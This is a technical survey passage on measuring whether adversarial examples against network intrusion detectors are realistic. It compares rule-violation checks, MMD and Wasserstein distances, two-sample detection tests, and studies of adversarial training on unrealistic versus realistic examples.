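With a list of rules that genuine traffic almost never breaks and a large reference sample, a researcher can measure both the violation rate of a set of adversarial examples and its distance from genuine traffic. The distance alone doesn't show whether the records could be real, because impossible records can match genuine traffic very closely, and genuine traffic can be far from the reference sample.

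### A perfect match that contains impossible flows

In a set of four genuine flows, two use TCP and have one SYN flag each, which opens the TCP connection. The other two use UDP, which has no flags. An attacker swaps the flag counts of one TCP flow and one UDP flow.

| Protocol | SYN flags before | SYN flags after | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| TCP | 1 | 0 | Yes, if the capture began after the connection opened |
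| UDP | 0 | 1 | No |
| UDP | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Two flows use TCP and two have a flag, both before and after the swap. Every distance that compares one feature at a time is therefore zero, even though one flow in four is now impossible.

Measures that compare both features together do detect the swap. In the next table, TCP is 1, UDP is 0, and the four flows represent the proportions of a large sample.

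| Joint measure | Identical samples | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Squared MMD, kernel width 1 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Jensen-Shannon over the four combinations | 0 | 0.31 |
| Difference in correlation | 0 | 1 |
| AUC of the best possible classifier | 0.5 | 0.75 |

*Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* (2024) also criticizes the usual similarity measures, using the example of a "logged in" flag that should be 1 only if the protocol is TCP. It proposes measures based on conditional mutual information, which is how much one feature reveals about another when a third is already known.

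Even a joint distance doesn't show that a particular flow is impossible. Lengthening half of the flows by the full range of the duration feature would also give a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, and all of those flows might be genuine. The distance shrinks as the fault becomes rarer, so with one swap per 1,000 flows it is only 0.002, but a rule would still find the UDP flow with a TCP flag.

### A tiny distance with every record void

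Suppose the attacker adds 0.01 to the UDP column of every record. This moves each record by 0.01, so the joint Wasserstein distance is 0.01, and the squared MMD at width 1 is at most 0.0001. But the column should hold 0 or 1, so every record fails an exact check.

Other distances can be large in this case. In the four-flow sample, half of the genuine records have a UDP value of 0 or less and none of the altered ones do, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for that column is 0.5. A classifier could separate the samples perfectly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 if the bins are narrow enough to separate 0 from 0.01 and 1 from 1.01, and 0 if they are too wide to separate either pair.

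A tolerance should allow only for errors that the pipeline can make, such as a rounding error of a millionth. A tolerance slightly above 0.01 would let every record pass, even though a one-hot encoder never outputs 0.01. It is better to count the record as invalid, then round each protocol column to 0 or 1 and run the detector again. If the rounded record still evades detection, the extra 0.01 was harmless. Otherwise, the evasion depended on a value that no traffic could produce.

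### Genuine traffic that is far away

New attacks can be far from the reference sample because nobody has recorded anything like them. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) tested detectors on classes of attack that were absent from their training data. To explain why the detectors missed some classes more than others, it measured the Wasserstein distance between each class and the training data, averaged over all features. The attacks were ordinary dataset records that nobody had altered to fool a model, but under a distance limit that excluded the furthest class, the attacks in that class would have counted as unrealistic.

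Harmless traffic from another site has the same problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared the benign traffic in three intrusion datasets with real traffic from a university and an internet provider, and found that the distributions differed. An altered flow that closely matches a public dataset may therefore stand out on a working network, and a harmless flow from that network may look unrealistic beside the dataset. (This study also averaged its Wasserstein distances over single features, nine of them, so neither study's figures would reveal the swapped flags.)

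### Which traffic to compare with

The choice of reference sample also determines what the distance measures. Suppose benign flows last 50, 60, 70 and 80 seconds, and password-guessing flows last 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. An attacker stretches the password-guessing flows to 20, 22, 24 and 26 seconds. The last two columns give the Wasserstein distance for duration alone.

| Reference sample | Question | Original attack | Altered attack |
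|---|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic | Would these flows blend in with harmless traffic? | 60 s | 42 s |
| Same attack class | Do they still look like this attack? | 0 s | 18 s |
| Whole dataset, half benign | Do they look like the recorded traffic overall? | 30 s | 28 s |

Benign traffic is the most useful reference for evasion, provided the study also reports how far the attack was from benign traffic before it was altered. If the original attack was 60 seconds away and the altered one is 42 seconds away, the alteration brought it closer, but the 42 seconds would look poor if reported alone.

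Measuring an adversarial example's distance from traffic in the same attack class is a better way to check whether it still resembles that attack, but a small distance doesn't prove that the attack works.

The whole dataset is the hardest reference to interpret because the distance depends on its mix of traffic. If 90% of the dataset were benign, the altered flows would be about 39 seconds away instead of 28, without any change to the flows.

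### How far apart real samples are

For MMD, we can calculate how far apart two samples from the same source will be on average. The usual "biased" estimate compares every record in a sample with every record in that sample, including itself. Let each sample have $m$ records, let $k(x,x) = 1$, and let $u$ be the mean kernel value between independent records. Of the $m^2$ comparisons within a sample, $m$ match a record with itself, so the average similarity is

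$$\frac{m + m(m-1)u}{m^2} = u + \frac{1-u}{m}$$

Between samples, no record meets itself, so the average is just $u$. The expected squared MMD is therefore

$$2\left(u + \frac{1-u}{m}\right) - 2u = \frac{2(1-u)}{m}$$

With $u = 0.2$, the squared MMD between two genuine samples averages 0.0008 when each has $m = 2{,}000$ records and 0.016 when each has 100. The lowest squared MMD that Kumar and colleagues reported for NetDiffuser was 0.0041, which is the average for two genuine samples of about 390 records at the same $u$. A published MMD is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the kernel.

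*A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes an unbiased estimate, which leaves out comparisons of each record with itself. The estimate averages zero when both samples come from the same source, but individual estimates fall above or below zero.

Interpreting a distance requires a baseline. A researcher can split real traffic at random into two halves, measure the distance between them and repeat this a few hundred times. Each half should contain as many records as each sample in the main comparison, because sampling noise depends on the sample size $m$. If the distance for the adversarial examples is larger than in 95% of the splits, it is probably more than sampling noise.

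The distance between two random halves of the genuine traffic reflects only sampling noise. Splitting the traffic by day or by site also captures ordinary variation over time and between networks. A set of adversarial flows might be further from genuine traffic than one random half is from the other, but closer than Tuesday's traffic is to Monday's. The flows would then differ measurably from genuine traffic, but an operator would have little reason to notice the difference.

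### Kernel width, scaling and dimension

A researcher can also make MMD small by choosing a wide kernel, which makes all records seem alike. In the earlier comparison of 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, 6, 7, 8, the squared MMD falls from 0.911 at width 1 to 0.0016 at width 100. With a very narrow kernel, each record resembles only itself, so the biased estimate is about $2/m$ for nearly any two samples, genuine or not.

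The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets the width to the median distance between pairs of records. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances, though little theory explains why. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tried six widths and found that the median heuristic was about as good as the best fixed width, while the narrowest and widest detected fewer differences. But if each comparison uses its own median, a set of very distant examples also widens the kernel used to measure it. Researchers comparing several attacks should therefore use the same width for all of them, preferably one calculated from genuine traffic.

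The heuristic also depends on how the features are scaled. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (2015) shows that the squared width is roughly twice the total variance of the features. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1,000 bytes and 76 others have a standard deviation of 1, the width is about 1,414. Changing one of those 76 by ten standard deviations would then lower the similarity of two records by only 0.000025.

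Min-max scaling avoids this but is sensitive to outliers. In the first section's example, the longest training flow lasted 100 seconds, so a change of 10 seconds counted as 0.1. If one flow had lasted 10,000 seconds, the same change would count as 0.001.

MMD tests need a wider kernel as the number of features grows. For samples that differ in their means, *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) reports that these tests do poorly when the width grows more slowly than the square root of the number of features. With 77 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, two typical records are about 12.4 apart, so a kernel of width 1 gives them a similarity of effectively zero.

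Irrelevant features also hide faults. A Gaussian kernel over many features is the product of the kernels for the individual features. Suppose 75 other features are independent of the protocol and the SYN count, and their combined kernel has a mean value of 0.2. The squared MMD for the swapped flags then falls from 0.039 to 0.0077. With about 220 records in each sample, sampling noise alone would contribute as much.

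Wasserstein distance has a similar weakness. For $d$ independent features ($d > 2$), its sampling noise shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of records. With ten features, halving the noise takes about a thousand times as many records. The problem is less severe in practice because flow features are strongly correlated.

### Two-sample tests as detectors

Much of what we know about these distances comes from attempts to use them to detect adversarial examples. A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. It usually pools them, repeatedly shuffles the records into two new samples, and counts how often the new samples are at least as far apart as the original ones.

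In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must be distributed differently from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They tested this with MMD and a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical records. In most cases, 50 adversarial examples were enough for the test to detect a difference in all 200 trials. The JSMA attack on the digits required 100, and even 500 were too few for an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit.

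They also published a baseline from real data, which many later studies of traffic lack. The MMD between unaltered training and test digits was 0.105. JSMA's examples scored 0.14 and those from the decision-tree attack 0.1, slightly less than the baseline. Mirror images of ordinary digits scored 0.306, more than the 0.281 for FGSM with a small step, so a large distance can have a harmless cause.

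Grosse and colleagues point out that the Android data had only yes-or-no features, so fractional values were enough to identify any single record that FGSM had altered. The MMD test needed 50 records to detect the same attack.

They also compared two reference samples, one from the examples' original class and one from the class the model wrongly assigned. In intrusion detection, these would be attack traffic and benign traffic. They write that the assigned class worked better, but in their table the test needed fewer examples with the original class wherever the two results differ. The labels are probably swapped in either the text or the table, so the study doesn't settle which reference makes the test more sensitive.

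Carlini and Wagner replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Their own attack makes smaller changes, and MMD failed to detect 100 digits altered with it. MMD also failed on as many as 10,000 altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

Another of their results matters more for measuring realism. They estimated the density of the photographs inside a neural network and found that 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, so by that measure the altered images were usually more typical than the real ones. They also traced another detector's success on the digits to an artefact. The border pixels of real digits are nearly always exactly 0, and the attack left small positive values there, much like the 0.01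 in the protocol column.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, blamed MMD's failure to detect adversarial examples on how researchers had used it. The Gaussian kernel compared raw pixels poorly, nobody had tuned its width, and the tests assumed that adversarial examples were independent of each other. Gao and colleagues compared the features that a trained classifier extracts from the images, tuned the kernel to maximise detection, and used a resampling method that allows for dependence. Their test detected six kinds of attack better than earlier tests did.

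The noise formula above assumes independent records, so it would understate the noise in samples of related flows. For example, a researcher can easily make 1,000 adversarial flows from 50 originals, and a port scan produces thousands of nearly identical flows.

The improved test is still weak when the sample is small or when few of the images are adversarial. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that it detected PGD's examples in 29.2% of trials with 10 images and 83.2% with 50. When 100 images in a batch of 1,000 were adversarial, the test raised an alarm in 5.6% of trials, about the same as its false-alarm rate. They detected 96.1% of those batches by instead combining a measure of how spread out the images are with a measure of how they respond to random noise.

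Sensitive tests also react to harmless differences. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of unaltered photographs similar to CIFAR-10. Used separately, the two measures flagged 9.75% and 7.77% of its batches as adversarial, though the intended false-alarm rate was 5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether two samples are close enough instead of identical, the approach of *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025). When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, both measures still flagged over 99% of the PGD batches. For traffic, the distance between two ordinary days or sites would be a sensible threshold.

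Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest In-vehicle Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) applied MMD and a related measure, energy distance, to messages from a car's internal network. According to the paper, the test detects adversarial messages only in large batches.

### When an attack optimises the measure

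A distance measures a few properties of a sample. In ordinary traffic, those properties go together with many others because the same programs and protocols produce them all. An attack that minimises the distance has to imitate only the measured properties. For example, it could shuffle each feature's genuine values among the records, as happened with the swapped flags. Every per-feature distance would then be zero, but most of the resulting flows might be impossible.

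Zhou and colleagues tested how much detection falls when an attack targets the measure itself. Their measure of spread detected every batch of 10 examples from ordinary PGD. When the attack also minimised the difference in spread, the measure detected 18.6% of batches of 10 and 61.4% of batches of 50. Their combined test still detected 81.8% of batches of 10 when the attack targeted it directly.

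Evading a test can make an attack less effective. When Gao and colleagues optimised examples to fool a classifier and evade a fixed version of their test, 61.34% fooled the classifier, compared with 100% of ordinary adversarial examples. Adding more tests may not be enough to prevent evasion, though. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that works against several tests at once, and proposes training the kernels on such attacks as a defence.

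When an attack optimises a measure of realism, a good score on that measure becomes less informative, but a bad score still shows a problem. A UDP flow with a SYN flag is impossible even if the attack was designed to obey the rules. If an attack has minimised MMD and the result is still well above the baseline, the samples clearly differ. But a low MMD may show only that the optimisation worked, and a low violation rate is weak evidence of realism when the attack has already changed its records to satisfy the same rules. This partly applies to methods that train a model to imitate real flow records, such as NetDiffuser, so their examples also need to be tested with a measure that wasn't used to generate them.

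### Scoring one set of examples three ways

Some studies of synthetic traffic use both rules and distances. Ring and colleagues measured Euclidean distances alongside their plausibility checks, and *STAN* (2020) compared the distributions of real and generated traffic and separately checked the generated traffic against domain rules. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) generated 10,000 samples per dataset with each of several models, then scored them by Jensen-Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance and rule violations. The samples often violated the rules, except those from the paper's own model, which enforces rules during generation. Samples from models designed for network traffic followed the rules no better than those from general-purpose models. But these studies compare generators of ordinary synthetic traffic, not of adversarial examples.

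To settle how well the measures agree, someone would have to score the same adversarial examples by rules, distance and replay against a live target. A distance between whole samples can't rate individual records, so the study would need something like the distance to the nearest genuine flow, with a cutoff that 95% of new genuine flows meet. It should also put genuine flows from a second site through the same tests. The results for 1,000 examples might look like this (the numbers are invented):

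| Rules | Distance | Examples | Attack works on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all | Near | 300 | 150 |
| Obeys all | Far | 200 | 100 |
| Breaks at least one | Near | 200 | 0 |
| Breaks at least one | Far | 300 | 0 |

The rules and the distance agree on 600 of the 1,000 examples, where chance would give 500. Near examples succeed more often than far ones (30% against 20%), but the distance adds nothing to the rule check, because exactly half of the examples that obey the rules succeed whether they are near or far. With real examples, the distance might instead catch faults that the rules miss. A single correlation between the two scores couldn't distinguish these outcomes, so the whole table would have to be published.

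## Whether unrealistic examples still tell us anything

In the invented results above, 500 of the 1,000 examples break at least one rule, and none of those 500 works on replay. There are reasons to keep them even though they seem useless to an attacker. A detector that withstands impossible changes should withstand possible ones too, and impossible examples are easy to make. An attacker may also be able to get around a rule that seems to block an attack.

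### The worst-case argument

If a researcher tests a detector against every change up to a certain size, called the budget, and none of them fools it, then no realistic change within the budget will fool it either. The researcher doesn't have to work out which changes are realistic.

For a malicious record $x$, let $B(x)$ be the set of altered records that the test allows and $R(x)$ the set that a real attacker could produce. The worst-case evasion rate for either set, written $S$, is the share of malicious records for which at least one member of the set evades the detector:

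$$W_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } x' \in S(x_i) \text{ evades the detector}]$$

If $R(x)$ lies inside $B(x)$ for every record, then $W_R \le W_B$, so a worst-case rate of zero in the test proves that the rate for real attackers is also zero.

This fails if realistic changes exceed the budget. For the example flow in the first section, a budget of 0.05 per scaled feature covers padding the last packet by 100 bytes, which changes no feature by more than 0.02. It doesn't cover delaying that packet by 20 seconds, which any attacker can do, because the delay raises the longest gap from 4 to 24 seconds, or by 0.40 of the feature's range. A larger budget would include the delay, but it would also include more ordinary benign flows, and a detector that classified everything within the budget as malicious would raise false alarms on them.

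The proof also needs an exhaustive search or a mathematical guarantee that covers every record in the budget. Even if each of the flow's eight numerical features could take only ten values, there would be 100 million combinations. Attacks such as PGD try very few of them, so their evasion rate may be well below $W_B$.

Even a search along one straight line can miss the worst case. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* moves attack flows towards the average benign flow and scores detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct. For XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.619 when the flows moved 20% of the way, but was 0.820 when they moved 40%. An attacker allowed to go 40% of the way could therefore lower the score more by stopping at 20%.

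We can use this argument to show that a detector is safe within a budget, but a high evasion rate doesn't establish that the detector is vulnerable in practice. If $W_B$ is 90%, $W_R$ could be anything from 0 to 90%.

### Cheap examples

The argument about computing time is easier to check. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed several attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For botnet traffic, PGD took 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, an attack that keeps related features consistent, took 0.95 seconds. For Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which modifies the actual program files, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, generating 6,000 altered malware examples would take 12 seconds with PGD and about 75 hours with AIMED.

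Realistic attacks also take more work to set up. PGD comes with standard software libraries, but a rule-based attack usually needs an expert to write the rules, and anyone altering real malware has to run it in an isolated machine. The time and effort saved by using PGD matter most for adversarial training, in which a researcher adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data so that the detector learns to catch them. For botnet records, though, the realistic attack was only about eight times slower, which is a much weaker reason to avoid it.

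### Rules that an attacker can get around

*Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, examines whether the rules of network traffic make detectors harder to fool. It uses NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with two image datasets for comparison. Its attack is a version of JSMA that can raise or lower any feature, subject to rules learned from the data about which features can accompany each protocol.

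When a change conflicts with the protocol, the attack can switch the protocol too. In one example, the attack changes a UDP record's service from TFTP to FTP, which requires TCP. It then changes the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP flows don't use. The resulting record satisfies FTP's requirement, so enforcing that requirement doesn't stop the attack. Switching to TCP also gives the attack more features to change, because in the encoded NSL-KDD data, TCP is compatible with 112 features, compared with 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

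The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as on images. Against one NSL-KDD model, it succeeded on at least 99% of the records it tried in each attack class, changing about four encoded features on average. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that network constraints do not appear to add robustness.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The NSL-KDD model was poor even before the attack. The counts in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* imply that it classified 2,532 of the 6,416 unaltered malicious test records (39%) as benign, and the attack success rate excludes these records. The rules also covered compatibility with a protocol but not sums such as total bytes, so stricter rules might have stopped more examples.

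The study also didn't check whether the attacks still worked. The method often changed the service to IRC, a chat system, because NSL-KDD records with that service are mostly benign. But a flood aimed at a web server becomes a different attack if it goes to a chat server.

Sheatsley and colleagues recognised that it is hard to verify whether a modified network attack still works, so they locked random sets of features instead. They reasoned that if an adversarial method succeeds whichever features are locked, it should also succeed when the locked features are the ones the network attack depends on. In tests on 317 malicious records, the success rate began to drop sharply when the method could change only about 12 of the 41 original features, but it was still just under 50% with five.

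This is good evidence that the model had many weak spots, but weaker evidence about real attackers, because the features they control are not a random selection. The average success rate over random sets of features can be 50% even if evasion nearly always fails with the particular five features that an attacker can change without breaking the attack.

Still, the protocol example is a reason not to dismiss a weakness just because the first example that exposed it broke a rule. A search that takes the rule into account may find another way to exploit the same weakness. The rule-breaking example doesn't show whether that search would succeed, so someone has to run it.

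### The case for discarding them

The main objection to void examples is that they make detectors look weaker than they are, as the fall in severity after Grini and colleagues' filtering suggests. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) by repairing examples instead of removing them. They held features such as the protocol and service constant, kept other values within range, and preserved relationships between features. They also kept each feature's mean and standard deviation close to the original.

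They tested DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner against a neural network, and ZOO against a decision tree. The figures below are for untargeted attacks, where any misclassification counts as a success, including a false alarm on benign traffic.

| Attack | Dataset | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | UNSW-NB15 | 99.99% | Almost zero |
| DeepFool | IoT-23 | 95.15% | 34.36% |
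| Carlini-Wagner | UNSW-NB15 | 99.30% | 42.20% |

IoT-23 contains traffic from internet-connected devices. ZOO's success rate hardly changed, but it was already low, reaching only about 20% on UNSW-NB15 at its strongest setting.

These drops show how fragile the generic examples were, but they don't measure what an attacker who planned for the rules could do. Alhussien and colleagues applied the rules after each attack finished, as Simonetto and colleagues did with their solver. A search that includes the rules from the start, like Simonetto and colleagues' genetic search, may do much better.

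After the repair, only 80.88% of DeepFool's examples and 75.85% of Carlini-Wagner's were valid. Alhussien and colleagues attribute the remaining invalid examples to outliers in the data and to changes that disturbed the relationships between features.

Alhussien and colleagues then tried the examples on other models. Unrepaired DeepFool examples transferred 99.80% of the time between two neural networks that differed mainly in their training procedure. Most DeepFool examples, repaired or not, failed against a deep belief network, which has a different structure. ZOO's repaired examples succeeded 19.5% of the time against the decision tree but less than 2% of the time against a related model that combines many trees. The researchers concluded that transfer depends on how similar the models are, with or without constraints. An attacker who doesn't know the model would therefore face a further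 obstacle.

Void examples could also mislead a defender. A detector trained on records with 0.05 in the UDP column might learn to detect attacks by that fraction, which no real attack will contain. It would then do very well on similar test examples but no better than before on real traffic. Alhussien and colleagues report that adversarial training made most of their models more robust to unconstrained attacks but gave only some resilience against constrained ones.

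### Training on impossible records

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic ones. They compared three versions of each model: one with ordinary training, one trained on unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate, and one trained on examples from a realistic attack. They then tested all three against that same realistic attack.

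For botnet traffic, the study used three parts of CTU-13, each named after its botnet. PGD generated the unrealistic examples and FENCE the realistic ones. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the rules the study checked, and none of PGD's did. For malware, the study again used PGD for the unrealistic examples, and AIMED for the realistic ones. For text, the unrealistic attack changed letters ("pKorly executed comedy") and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. The table gives the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

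| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |
| Text: film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Text: news | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |

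In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on unrealistic examples gave full protection against the FENCE attack on botnet detectors, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. (Other passages of their paper give slightly lower botnet figures, such as a gain of 96 points from PGD, but the conclusion is the same.) Adding more unrealistic examples didn't help with text or malware, even when the number for malware rose from 1,500 to 6,000.

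The worst-case argument explains much of this pattern. In the botnet training, PGD and FENCE were both limited to an $L_2$ distance of 12. If FENCE kept to that limit in the test as well, its examples lay within the region that PGD could search. In the malware test, PGD's largest changes were much smaller than AIMED's, so at least some of the realistic changes were outside the region the model had trained on. Similarly, letter changes don't include replacing words with synonyms. But the botnet result doesn't prove the argument, because PGD's search was not exhaustive and stopped as soon as an example fooled the model.

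Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the results to the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. PGD's changes had average similarities of 0.88 to 0.97 with FENCE's, compared with 0.39 with AIMED's. On Neris, both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent from port 443.

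Direction can't be the whole explanation, since the two text attacks had similarities of about 0.9 and protection was still only partial. Size is a less convincing explanation for the botnet results. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive, but by their own measure FENCE moved records about four times as far on Neris and Virut. The three tasks also used different kinds of model and different training procedures, which could explain some of the differences.

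The malware test also included MoEvA2, an attack whose examples obeyed every rule that Dyrmishi and colleagues checked. Training on them left accuracy against AIMED at 75.75%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Obeying the rules therefore didn't guarantee that an example was useful for training, and discarding examples that broke them would have removed the PGD examples that helped with botnets.

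However, the perfect botnet scores count only botnet records, so a detector that labelled every record malicious would also score 100%. The study does report each detector's AUC on ordinary data, which hardly changed after PGD training (from 97.54% to 97.30% on Neris). But AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it can't show how many false alarms the trained detector raised. On Rbot, the AUC was only 63.52% even before adversarial training.

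FENCE is also a feature-space attack, and Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no packet-level attack on botnet detectors that they could use instead. Their result shows that training on impossible records can protect a detector against records that obey the rules, but not whether it protects against packet-level attacks or a different search method, such as Simonetto and colleagues' genetic one.

### Narrower claims in recent work

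Two studies from 2026 report feature-space results without claiming that anyone could send the altered records as traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* prevents negative values and fractional packet counts, keeps retransmitted bytes below total bytes, and leaves the protocol and similar features unchanged. It also includes 15,000 unaltered benign flows alongside the 15,000 altered attack flows to measure the false alarm rate, which stayed below 1% for both detectors.

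Real robustness could be higher or lower than the test suggests. Some of the changes may be impossible at the packet level, which would leave real attackers with fewer options than the test allowed, so the detector should do at least as well against them. On its own, this would make the results a lower bound on robustness, although the paper gives it as the reason for calling them an upper bound. But the test also moved every flow towards the same average benign flow, and the paper notes that a stronger attacker could aim for a nearby benign flow instead.

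The paper recommends RoBERTa-LoRA, a language model that reads each record as text, to operators worried about attackers who can manipulate flow features. When the flows moved halfway, RoBERTa-LoRA had an F1 of 0.945 against XGBoost's 0.772. The recommendation is reasonable only if RoBERTa-LoRA also outperforms XGBoost on flows that such attackers can really produce, which the study did not test.

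Nassiri and colleagues are more careful. They attacked XGBoost and two tabular foundation models. The foundation models are pretrained on large amounts of other data and classify a new record using labelled examples supplied with it. Nassiri and colleagues call the result a "model-space vulnerability". They also compared each attack with random noise of the same maximum size, to distinguish weakness to deliberate attack from general fragility.

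On CIC-IDS2017, the attack changed the predictions of one foundation model, TabICL, 35.1 percentage points more often than noise did when each feature could move by 0.05 standard deviations. At 0.50 standard deviations, the attack's success rate was high but only 0.6 points above that of noise, so the model was sensitive to nearly any large disturbance. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from connected devices, the attack changed 64.7% of predictions and noise changed 26.1%, also at 0.50 standard deviations.

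Researchers no longer have to build every test with realistic constraints themselves. Nassiri and colleagues point to TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark that standardises robustness tests under such constraints. A shared benchmark would make results from different detectors easier to compare. They also point to CAPGD, an attack that repairs records to satisfy the constraints. Their own attack borrows from CAPGD but skips the repair, and they leave a comparison with full CAPGD to future work.

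### Which uses need realism

Realism matters most when a researcher wants to estimate risk. An organisation deciding whether to replace a detector needs to know how many working attacks would get past it, and void examples can't be included in that count. The one exception is the worst-case argument, which applies only in the rare case that a test finds no evasions and meets both of the argument's conditions.

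Realism matters least when the aim is to find a model's weak spots. The frequent changes to IRC in NSL-KDD showed that the model treated one service as a sign of harmless traffic, which would be worth knowing even if every altered record were impossible. Sheatsley and colleagues found features like this by counting how often the attack changed each one. A defender could do the same, then check which of these features a sender can control and try to exploit those with real packets.

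Adversarial training falls between these two, and existing results are too mixed to settle whether it needs realistic examples. A better experiment would train one type of detector on the same traffic in four ways: without adversarial examples, with generic ones, with ones that obey the rules, and with ones computed from altered packets. It would set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, then attack them all with a packet-level method that none had trained on, counting only attacks that still work. Repeating the experiment with larger changes allowed in the generic examples would show whether protection improves once those changes cover the ones that altering packets can produce.

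Generic examples might still rank detectors correctly, but that needs a separate test. A researcher could score ten detectors with both generic examples and working packets. If the two rankings were nearly the same, the generic examples, which are easier to make, would be good enough for choosing between detectors, even if they gave evasion rates that were far too high.
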